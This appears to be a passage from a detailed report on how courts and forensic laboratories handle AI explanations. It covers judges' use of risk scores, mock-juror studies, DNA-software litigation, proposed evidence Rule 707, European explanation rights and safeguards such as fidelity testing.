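A faithful explanation can leave a judge with a false belief. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting US state judges to think aloud as they decided whether to release fictional defendants before trial. The judges all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor checklist. They saw its recommendation and made a decision. They then saw counterfactuals, each showing one change to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise their decision.

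At first the judges took these changes as real. One looked at a counterfactual for a defendant who had missed two court dates and concluded that the defendant had now missed only one. Another saw some changes that made the recommendation stricter and others that made it more lenient, and asked which of them described the defendant. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally ignored them.

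The researchers suspected that their instructions were at fault, so they gave the last four judges a live presentation with examples of how to use counterfactuals. Nearly all of these judges could then explain what counterfactuals were, but they still didn't use them. One judge was a partial exception and reacted as the researchers had hoped. This judge said that if a single factor moved the recommendation by several steps, it would raise doubts about "the underlying math" and prompt questions about the tool.

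Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training caused the confusion. Judges often reason about hypotheticals, such as whether a victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted more carefully. Those hypotheticals are about what a person did, but a counterfactual explanation is about how a model works. The counterfactuals were accurate, because the researchers had run the altered records through the tool. Even so, a judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one and detained the defendant would do the same harm as if the printout had been false.

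Eight judges are a small sample, even when they all react the same way. If all eight members of a random sample make the same mistake, up to 31 percent of judges might still not make it, because even if only 69 percent did, the chance of all eight making it would be $0.69^8$, or about 5 percent. The researchers also recruited these judges through direct requests and referrals, not at random.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts and concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. In the first randomized trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations 70 percent of the time. But their decisions were no better or worse than those of judges without it at separating defendants who would reoffend from those who would not. The 70 percent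 figure also overstates the tool's influence, because it includes cases in which the judge would have released the defendant anyway.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. Judges frequently overrule them, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool faded over time. Whether overruling helps seems to depend on the judge. In a study of 62 judges, those who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved violence or other aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

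These studies are better evidence about readable tools than about explained black boxes. The Public Safety Assessment adds up its factors with whole-number weights, so it is close to the interpretable model that Rudin recommends. Judges can see what goes into it, but several of the eight who thought aloud said they paid more attention to the charge or the defendant's history than to the scores. Making a tool interpretable evidently doesn't ensure that judges will use it.

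Judges may also cite a risk score without letting it guide their decision. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts and found that they cited scores selectively, to justify punitive conditions that eased pressures such as heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. This fits the modest effects in the field studies, since a score cited afterwards may not have changed the decision.

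A wrong explanation could do harm in such a court even if it persuaded nobody. If a printout wrongly attributed a high score to missed court dates, a judge who had already decided to detain the defendant could cite that reason, and the defence would have to answer it in a hearing that typically lasts about five minutes.

Esthappan also cites a national survey in which 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, while 79 percent said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Some judges apparently follow scores they don't much trust. One of the eight judges in the think-aloud study reported doing so because the court was running a pilot programme and had asked judges to go along with the tool. In courts like that, a wrong explanation might lower a judge's trust without changing any decisions.

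### Jurors

Jurors usually hear forensic evidence explained by an expert witness. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three studies, none involving AI, with 1,853 mock jurors. The jurors read about a murder trial in which an expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door belonged to the defendant. The more satisfying jurors found the explanation, the more expertise they saw in the witness and the more often they voted guilty. Each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction scale was associated with 44 to 88 percent higher odds of a guilty verdict. The witness's education had no significant effect on verdicts.

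However, the jurors' verdicts could have influenced their ratings of the explanation, rather than the reverse. Jurors gave their verdicts first, and those who had just voted guilty may have judged the evidence that supported their verdict more favorably.

The third study, with 738 of the jurors, avoided this problem by changing the testimony. Everyone read the same conclusion with the same basis, but in one version the expert spoke clearly and confidently, and in the other the expert was hesitant and casual and kept saying "like". Clear speech raised satisfaction from 5.7 to 6.1 and made the witness seem more expert, but it did not significantly change verdicts. Gittings and colleagues did find an indirect effect through perceived expertise, as jurors who saw the witness as more expert voted guilty more often, but the relationship between perceived expertise and verdicts is again only a correlation.

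The experiment changed how plausible an explanation sounded without changing what it claimed. It suggests that a fluent witness can gain credibility regardless of the quality of the evidence. This might also be true of a witness who describes a model's reasoning wrongly, but nobody in these studies heard a false explanation.

Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, had 569 mock jurors read testimony about a robbery in which the only evidence against the defendant was a comparison of two bullets. Some jurors read only a firearms examiner's conclusion. Others also read that a bullet-matching algorithm had reached the same conclusion, and then read testimony from one of its developers. Some versions of the testimony included pictures.

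The algorithm did not discernibly change how credible jurors found the examiner or how reliable they found the evidence. But the experiment could hardly have detected an increase, because 94 percent of the jurors rated the examiner's credibility in the top two categories. The examiner's conclusion mattered much more. When the examiner reported a match, 62 percent of jurors voted to convict, compared with 7 percent when the comparison was inconclusive and 5 percent when the examiner ruled out a match.

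Of the 259 jurors who read about the algorithm, 250 found its developer moderately or extremely credible, but only 65 said they understood everything about its method, compared with 99 who said the same of the examiner's method. Most jurors evidently didn't need to follow an explanation completely to believe the person who gave it. Because the algorithm always agreed with the examiner, the experiment cannot show what jurors would do if the two conflicted, or if a lawyer showed on cross-examination that the developer had described the algorithm wrongly.

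### Which studies changed the explanation

Few of these studies changed the quality of an explanation:

| Study | Participants | What varied | Did explanation quality vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Bastani, bail | Experts in law and criminal justice | Whether the explanation left out race and gender | Yes |
| *Explainable deep learning framework*, insulin | Clinicians | Whether the reasons for a dose were shuffled | Yes |
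| Gittings and colleagues, third study | Mock jurors | How clearly a human expert spoke | Only the delivery |
| *The effect of medical explanations* | Radiologists | Diagnosis alone, list of diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning | Only the format |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | Whether the AI was biased and whether it came with heat maps | Not separately from the AI |
| Brain scans | Neurosurgeons | Whether they had AI predictions and heat maps | No |
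| Yacoby and colleagues | Judges | Whether they had seen counterfactuals, and how much coaching they got | No |
| Kokje and colleagues, third experiment | Online participants | Whether labels came with similarity ratings | No |
| Wazzan and colleagues | People on a college campus | Whether heat maps were available | No |
| Ng | Face-matching professionals and novices | Whether the AI's label was right | No explanations |
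| Court trial of the Public Safety Assessment | Judges | Whether they received the assessment | No |
| Rogers and Vanderplas | Mock jurors | Whether testimony included an algorithm and pictures | No |

Researchers also have to give professionals and laypeople the same task, as Ng did, to measure the effect of expertise. The bail experiment had no lay group, so researchers can't tell whether the experts' training protected them a little, made no difference or made them easier to fool.

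## What courts require of AI that cannot fully explain itself

The law partly settles how far judges and jurors should trust a forensic tool or a risk score by requiring someone to show something about it, but what they must show varies. Evidence rules mostly require a reliable method, which is close to Shen's and London's view that trust should come from testing. Rules on disclosure and cross-examination require an account that the other side can challenge. This fits Rudin's concern that people should be able to find a model's mistakes, though an opponent can sometimes do that better with the program's code than with an explanation. The duty to give reasons reflects the moral view that people are owed the grounds for a decision about them, however accurate it is.

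A tool can satisfy one of these requirements and fail the others. The maker of the 23-year-old defendant's risk tool might prove its scores are accurate but keep the formula secret, so the defence cannot look for mistakes. The judge might then give legally adequate reasons for detaining the defendant without knowing what the score was based on.

### Rule 702 and expert evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in American federal courts. The side that calls an expert must show that each of these is more likely true than not:

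1. The testimony will help the jury, or a judge sitting without one, to understand the evidence or decide a fact.
2. It rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, federal judges have assessed a method's reliability by considering factors such as whether anyone has tested it and how often it is wrong. Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which depends on whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method.

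In principle, a face-matching system could meet all four conditions even if no one could explain a particular match, as long as an expert could show that the system has a low error rate on similar photographs. Explanation matters more when error rates are missing. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) quotes official guidance from 2000 that requires a witness who relies mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. This standard is looser than PCAST's.

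Evidence rules do not cover some of the decisions in which AI matters most. Rule 702 does not apply when a federal judge sets bail or imposes a sentence, and many states have similar exceptions. A defendant who wants to challenge a risk score at those hearings usually has to rely on the constitutional right to due process, which sets a much vaguer standard.

A party might also avoid Rule 702's conditions at trial by not calling an expert. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, gives the example of face-recognition evidence from a witness who ran the system but has no idea how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such a witness.

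### Proposed Rule 707

In response, the committee drafted a new Rule 707. Machine output offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek comments on the draft, with the Department of Justice opposed, and the judiciary published it that August.

By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee redrafted the rule in response:

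| | Published in August 2025 | Redrafted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| **Conditions** | A reference to Rule 702 | The same four conditions, written out |
| **Expert needed to establish reliability** | Not specified | Ordinarily yes, but other proof may do in exceptional circumstances |
| **Exempt** | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
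| **Advance notice to the other side** | Not in the rule | Required |

Under the guidance that accompanies the redraft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. This presumption is close to Rudin's position. The party can overcome it if an expert describes how the system learned and shows, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate, an exception close to Shen's position.

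The exception does not require anyone to explain the output in the case. A description of how developers trained a face-matching system does not show why it matched the defendant's face. Under the guidance, judges also consider whether the other side received enough information about "how and why the process works". A feature list could help satisfy a judge on that point, but the draft does not require anyone to test whether the list is faithful.

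Some opponents, including the Department of Justice, thought the rule premature. The Department argued that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could manage with their existing powers. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Owens accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but she did not accept this for an AI tool's conclusions about patterns or relationships in those contents.

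The scope of the rule was also hard to settle. According to National Law Review, the American Association for Justice objected that the published version could impose expert standards on surveillance footage and location data that courts routinely admit. National Law Review also reports fears that the cost of technical experts would favour wealthier parties. *AI Forensic Tools* (National Law Review, 2026) adds that makers of proprietary tools may refuse to disclose their training data and validation studies. It treats this as a conflict between reliability hearings and trade secrets, but a judge could respond by excluding the tool's output.

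The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) warned that the rule might encourage unreliable evidence instead of keeping it out. Critics feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would look like permission to offer it that way. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right, and the redraft's presumption in favour of an expert would restrict the practice.

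Others objected to borrowing from Rule 702 at all. Testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) includes a request for standards written for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt terms meant for human experts. But courts would then apply one set of standards to an expert who relied on an AI tool and another to the same tool used without an expert.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts and trial lawyers before putting the redraft out for comment. National Law Review reports that in June the Standing Committee, which supervises it, sent the rule back for more work. The consultation took place in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, so they could not say exactly when the rule would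 apply.

By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revives the rule, it will take years to come into force. Furman had told members in May that a rule published for comment in summer 2026 could not take effect until December 2028.

### Treating AI statements as hearsay

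Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes instead to widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. If the officer were repeating another person's conclusion, the hearsay rule would usually forbid it, because that person is not in court to answer questions. Under Bellin's proposal, courts could still admit some AI statements, since hearsay law has many exceptions.

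Treating a chatbot's statements as hearsay avoids a reliability hearing whenever an ordinary witness quotes one, which should appeal to people worried about cost. It also puts the burden on the party that wants to use the statement. But many hearsay exceptions cover circumstances in which people are likely to be truthful, such as speaking in the shock of an event or describing symptoms to a doctor. Nothing comparable makes a language model's statements likely to be accurate, so judges would have to work out new grounds for deciding which ones deserve an exception.

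Furman's committee rejected hearsay as a solution because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. If a lawyer asked a chatbot why it named the defendant, the answer would be another post-hoc explanation, and Young's experiments with planted hints suggest that it might leave out what actually influenced the model. Cross-examination works on human witnesses partly because they remember some of what they saw and did, whereas a chatbot's answer might show only that it can produce another plausible account.

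### Loomis and the secret risk score

The best-known American case about an unexplained score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending on all three scales.

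The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the secret formula made it impossible to check whether the score was accurate. An expert witness testified for Loomis that the judge did not know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with, and that showing courts the bar charts misinformed them. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that COMPAS's developer had not designed it for sentencing and refused to disclose the algorithm.

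All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. They allowed judges to consider COMPAS within certain limits, as long as it did not determine the outcome. Reports to sentencing judges must now carry written warnings, including one that COMPAS's developer does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores. The justices also thought Loomis could partly check his score, because much of its information came from public records and his own answers. Glenn Rodríguez's experience shows the limits of checking only the inputs.

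Doubt about how COMPAS worked reduced the weight that judges may give its score, but did not make the score inadmissible. It is uncertain whether the written warnings change what judges do. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, telling people a system's accuracy made almost no difference to how well they used it.

The decision depends heavily on the sentencing judge's later explanation that the scores had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them. Researchers can test such a claim about a model by removing an input and running it again, but nobody can rerun a sentencing hearing. Esthappan's interviews suggest that judges sometimes cite scores to justify decisions they already wanted to make, which would fit this judge's account. But a high score could equally have made the other factors look worse.

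In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that judges who consider a risk score must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. She also complained that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, because the justices got few answers when they asked how it worked.

### Pickett and the DNA software

Five years later, judges in New Jersey refused to take a secret program on trust. In April 2017, police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby, then found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Traditional analysis linked his DNA to the mask, but the DNA on the revolver did not meet the criteria for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele identified Pickett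 as a source of the DNA on the gun.

TrueAllele is designed for samples that are very small or mix several people's DNA. A fragment of someone's DNA may fail to register, or contamination may add one that belongs to nobody involved. The program models these possibilities and calculates a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the defendant contributed})}{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{an unrelated person contributed instead})}$$

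A ratio of 1,000 means that the data would be 1,000 times as likely if the defendant had contributed as if they had not. The odds that the defendant contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they may not be 1,000 to 1. The ratio itself depends on modelling choices that a juror never sees, such as the program's assumed rate of missing fragments.

Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days at a hearing on whether the company's program met the *Frye* test. The defence asked for the source code before cross-examining him, and the trial judge refused. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. They held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the code, the test records and the bug reports, under an order that keeps them from competitors. They said a judge should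 weigh the reasons for the request, how specific it is and how well the court can protect the company's secrets.

The state had validation studies, but Perlin had been involved in them. The appeal judges also distinguished the validity of a statistical method from whether the software carries it out correctly. No independent group had ever checked whether TrueAllele's software did. The judges cited reviews that had found mistakes in other forensic programs. One exposed significant errors in a breathalyzer's code, and another led New York City to abandon a DNA program it had used in thousands of prosecutions.

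According to the opinion, reviewers also found errors in STRmix, a rival DNA program, after its makers had to reveal the code. STRmix (2021) responded that some statements about its software in briefs supporting Pickett were incorrect. Even without STRmix, the breathalyzer and the New York program show that courts can accept forensic software for years before anyone finds serious faults.

The appeal judges doubted the company's account of TrueAllele and withheld trust in the program until the defence could examine it, though they did not find it unreliable. This was more careful than rejecting the tool or accepting its maker's assurances. The case also shows why an opponent might prefer code to an explanation. A feature list would have shown which parts of the DNA data raised the ratio, but not a programming mistake that affected all of them.

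This remedy suits TrueAllele because people wrote its rules and an expert can check them line by line. A neural network's source code mostly describes how to train and run it. The network stores what it learned in millions or billions of numbers, which no one can read line by line. A defendant facing evidence from a neural network would gain more from permission to run it on altered inputs, as in the removal and keeping tests.

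Different modelling choices can reverse a result. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023), by the forensic-science scholar William Thompson, compares the two DNA programs' results for a single sample from a federal case. STRmix calculated that the DNA results were 24 times more likely if the suspect had not contributed to the sample, while TrueAllele calculated that they were at least 1.2 million times more likely if the suspect had. If the other evidence had put the odds that the suspect contributed at 1 to 1,000, TrueAllele's lowest figure would have raised them to 1,200 to 1, while STRmix's would have cut them to 1 to 24,000.

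Thompson compared the two programs' results at each location on the DNA and traced their disagreement to differences in thresholds, estimates of each contributor's share of the mixture, and other assumptions. Even a fully faithful explanation of each program would therefore not have settled which to believe. Settling that requires testing the programs on samples that come from known people and closely resemble the sample in the case.

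### The 3M expert and ChatGPT

In a 2026 Texas trial, lawyers obtained an unusually direct record of how an expert had produced an explanation. Victims of a 2020 factory explosion in Houston that killed three people sued 3M over its safety checks on the gas alarms. 3M hired an engineer named Autenrieth to report on whether its technicians had met the standard of care. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Autenrieth asked ChatGPT for an "exceptional" report defending 3M and showing that it was "0% at fault".

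The plaintiffs' lawyers learned this from a five-page list of sources among 14,000 pages of documents, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). During questioning before the trial, Autenrieth handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that Autenrieth first denied that AI had written the report, then said it had helped with "formatting and everything else".

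An expert's report should give the reasons that led to the opinion. If Autenrieth chose the conclusion and ChatGPT supplied the reasons, the report misrepresented the expert's thinking even if every fact in it was true. Autenrieth testified to having formed an opinion before using ChatGPT, and 3M said the engineer had reviewed the facts independently. If so, Autenrieth was using ChatGPT for help with writing. But a prompt that sets the conclusion in advance gives a jury good reason to wonder which account is right.

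Doubt about the report spread to the witness. 3M's lawyers took Autenrieth off their witness list, and the plaintiffs then called the engineer so that the jury would hear about the prompts. The jury found 3M negligent and assigned it 30 percent of the fault in a $61.5 million verdict. Adam Lewis, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told CBS News that the testimony affected the outcome. Nobody can confirm this, because the jury also heard other evidence about the alarms. 3M intends to appeal.

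Opponents will not always get such a record. The Texas court did not order Autenrieth to hand over the prompts. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, however, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an expert to disclose the prompts used to narrow down the defendants' documents with AI, because the judge considered that narrowing part of the expert's method. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

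Prompts are much better evidence about the person who wrote them than about the model. They may show that an expert asked for a one-sided report, but not why ChatGPT selected one document and ignored another. Disclosing them could therefore still leave an error in that selection undetected.

### European rights to an explanation

Outside the courtroom, European law gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that made a decision about them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" if the decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

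In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice largely settled what explanation people are owed for automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that a customer in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to obtain the result. Sending a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If the assessor claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

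The phrase "actually applied" is as close as any of these laws comes to requiring a faithful explanation. If the real model used income, a surrogate that reproduces the credit score from postcode does not describe the principles actually applied, and on a literal reading the assessor would break the law by sending it. But the Court set no minimum fidelity and did not explain how to test an explanation of a black box. A customer who receives a plausible but unfaithful explanation would usually have no reason to complain.

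The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell customers how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The assessor can check such a counterfactual explanation by running the model on the altered data. But the assessor could choose which counterfactual to give, and even a true one may leave out most of the model's reasoning.

The GDPR right would do little for the 23-year-old defendant. The regulation does not cover criminal proceedings, which have a separate directive, and a decision is not automated if a judge reads the score and then decides. The Court narrowed that second gap for ordinary credit scoring in 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

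Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision with help from AI. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including some in policing, credit and the courts. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide this explanation, but it may know no more than the person asking about how the system calculated its result.

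A court could probably answer such a request by saying that the score was one of four factors and that the judge gave it moderate weight. This would describe the AI's role but not how it calculated the score. Article 86 also does not cover AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, as diagnostic software often is. A patient would have to rely on the GDPR or medical law instead.

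Under the Act, most duties for high-risk systems were originally to start in August 2026, including the duty to design them so that users can interpret their output. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

### The judge's own reasons

A judge who uses AI still has to give reasons for the decision. According to the *Loomis* opinion, Wisconsin courts can set aside a sentence if it lacks "an explained judicial reasoning process" or relies on improper factors or facts outside the record. The European Court of Human Rights likewise requires national courts to state the grounds for their decisions clearly enough that the parties can use any right of appeal.

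Juries are an exception. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a jury may convict without giving reasons if other safeguards, such as precise questions for the jury to answer, let the accused understand the verdict. American criminal juries usually give only their verdict. The law thus tolerates some unexplained human decisions, though everyone in court can hear the evidence and instructions given to the jury.

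An appeal court examines whether the stated reasons support the decision and whether the record supports the reasons. It can rarely find out whether they were the judge's real reasons. The duty to give reasons is therefore much better at exposing incorrect explanations than unfaithful ones. If a judge repeats a printout's wrong count of prior arrests, an appeal court can find the mistake in the file. But when the count is right and the printout doesn't show that the score came mainly from age, the judge's reasons will match the record and the appeal will probably fail.

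The same weakness appears in most of the rules, although they protect people in different ways:

| Rule or case | What someone has to provide | Does it require a faithful explanation of the AI's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 and the redraft of Rule 707 | Proof of a reliable method, reliably applied | No, if validation shows a low error rate |
| *Loomis* | Warnings about the score and independent reasons for the sentence | No |
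| *Pickett* | Source code and test records | No, but the defence can check how the program works |
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The procedure and principles actually applied | Apparently yes, but with no set test |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly |
| A judge's duty to give reasons | Grounds that support the decision | No |

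Garrett and Rudin's proposed right to a glass box would close this gap in criminal cases, because the tool's explanation would be its actual calculation. Under present law, a defendant whose printout left out the role of age would have to show that the tool relied on it. The defendant would need to obtain the formula or run the tool again with a different age, and *Loomis* gave defendants no right to do either.

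## Safeguards for courts and laboratories that use explained AI

Since the law rarely requires an explanation to be faithful, courts and laboratories that use a black box have to protect themselves against unfaithful ones. Several safeguards exist, but much of the evidence for them comes from lay people with little at stake:

| When | Safeguard | People in the experiments | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
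| Before use | Measure fidelity on the laboratory's own kind of case | None needed | Permission to run the tool on altered inputs |
| Before use | Test users with planted wrong explanations | Lay people and clinicians | Staff time, and cases with known answers |
| During use | Record a conclusion before seeing the AI's | Almost all lay people | A little time on each case |
| During use | Delay the AI's answer or show it only on request | Lay people only | Time, and a system that feels more complex |
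| During use | Show reasons for and against the AI's answer | Lay people only | More to read |
| During use | Adapt explanations to the user's trust | Lay people and doctors | Immediate feedback on the right answer |
| In the report | State what the explanation is, how faithful it was in tests and what it cannot show | Lay people only, for similar statements about accuracy | A few sentences |

### Measuring fidelity on casework

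Suppose a laboratory wants to buy a face-matching system that explains each match with a heat map of the regions that made two photographs seem similar. The vendor may have tested these maps on sharp passport photographs, while the laboratory mostly receives stills from security cameras. The laboratory should repeat the removal and keeping tests on images from its own past cases. For example, it could cover the highlighted regions, run the comparison again and see how far the similarity score falls. Covering part of a face can change the score just because the picture looks odd, so the laboratory should also cover random regions of the same size and compare the two drops in score.

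Suppose it tests 1,000 comparisons and gets these results:

| Images | Comparisons | Faithful explanations | Unfaithful explanations | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Poor | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **920** | **80** | **92%** |

An examiner who knew only the overall figure would underestimate how often explanations are wrong for poor images. About one explanation in twelve is wrong overall, but for poor images it is one in five. Poor images make up a fifth of the comparisons and produce half of the unfaithful explanations. The overall figure also depends on the share of poor images. If four fifths of another laboratory's images were poor, only 83 percent of the same software's explanations would be faithful.

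Examiners could then use image quality to judge when an explanation might be wrong, much as engineers use a gas's volume to judge when the ideal gas law might be inaccurate. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often explanations fail. If the laboratory had tested 40 comparisons of poor-quality images and found eight unfaithful explanations, the true rate could plausibly be between 10 and 35 percent. If it had found 40 in 200, the range would narrow to 15 to 26 percent.

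Fidelity is in one way easier to measure than accuracy. It concerns only what the software computed, so the laboratory can use old cases even if nobody ever learned whether the photographs showed the same person. But the laboratory must be able to run the system on altered images, which a vendor may not allow. The laboratory has the most leverage to demand this access before it signs the contract.

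### Testing users with planted errors

The laboratory can test how examiners respond to wrong explanations, which fidelity figures do not measure. It can give them comparisons with known answers and plant wrong explanations in some, alongside both right and wrong advice. Some planted explanations should be factually incorrect, such as a note about a scar that neither photograph shows. Others should be plausible but unfaithful, such as a map that highlights the eyes when the score came mainly from the hairline. Nobody could spot the unfaithful map by looking at the photographs, so the laboratory should measure how often it changes an examiner's conclusion.

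The insulin study, in which researchers shuffled the reasons for a dose, shows that professionals can take such a test. Choosing where to plant the errors is harder. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in the explanation for the easiest case, and most participants missed it. People who spent under two seconds on their final decision were right at least as often as those who took longer. Missing an error in an easy case may therefore mean only that people saved their effort for harder cases.

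*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) provides a stronger reason to use difficult cases. The researchers asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or physician. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw which words had most influenced the suggestion, according to LIME. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when working without AI.

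The highlighted words made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions about easy biographies. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest ones, where the highlights may even have increased agreement with the AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use an explanation to check an answer only if they already have a fair idea of the right answer.

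A laboratory that tested its examiners only on sharp photographs might therefore conclude that heat maps protect them from mistakes. With poor images, the maps could be less faithful and less useful for catching errors. The laboratory can identify its hard cases as the researchers did, by having several examiners judge each pair without AI and seeing where they disagree.

Testing examiners with planted errors takes many cases. An examiner who isn't misled by any of 20 planted errors might still fall for up to 14 percent of such errors in the long run. If half the cases in a session contain errors, examiners will probably be more suspicious than in ordinary work. Spreading the planted cases over months of routine work would be more realistic, but someone would then have to keep them out of real case files.

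### Recording a conclusion first

Once the tool is in use, the simplest safeguard is to have examiners or judges write down their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this on lay people. They asked 1,156 participants to estimate the risk that defendants would be rearrested or miss court before trial, and 732 to estimate the risk that borrowers would default. The score for each estimate was

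$$1 - (\text{estimate} - \text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An estimate of 30 percent for a defendant who caused no trouble therefore scores 0.91. The average scores were:

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| **People without the tool** | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| **People who saw the tool's estimate at once** | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| **People who made their own estimate first** | 0.782 | 0.813 |
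| **The tool alone** | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Asking people to make their own estimate before seeing the tool's gave the best results of any design in both settings, though by a small margin. Adding an explanation of which factors had raised or lowered the tool's estimate made no significant difference. Estimating first also reduced a racial gap in how people adjusted the tool's estimate. Those who saw it at once tended to raise it for Black defendants and lower it for white ones, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. The gap was 0.6 points among people who estimated first.

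However, the participants did not become better at recognising the tool's mistakes. No design led them to reliably depend on it more when its estimates were better. Some of the gain seems to have come from practice, because even their first estimates for each case were better than those of people who never saw the tool. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the tool's estimates for earlier cases had trained them.

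Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied what happens when the AI is wrong. Their 199 lay participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75 percent of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful user could notice when one, such as bread, was missing. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

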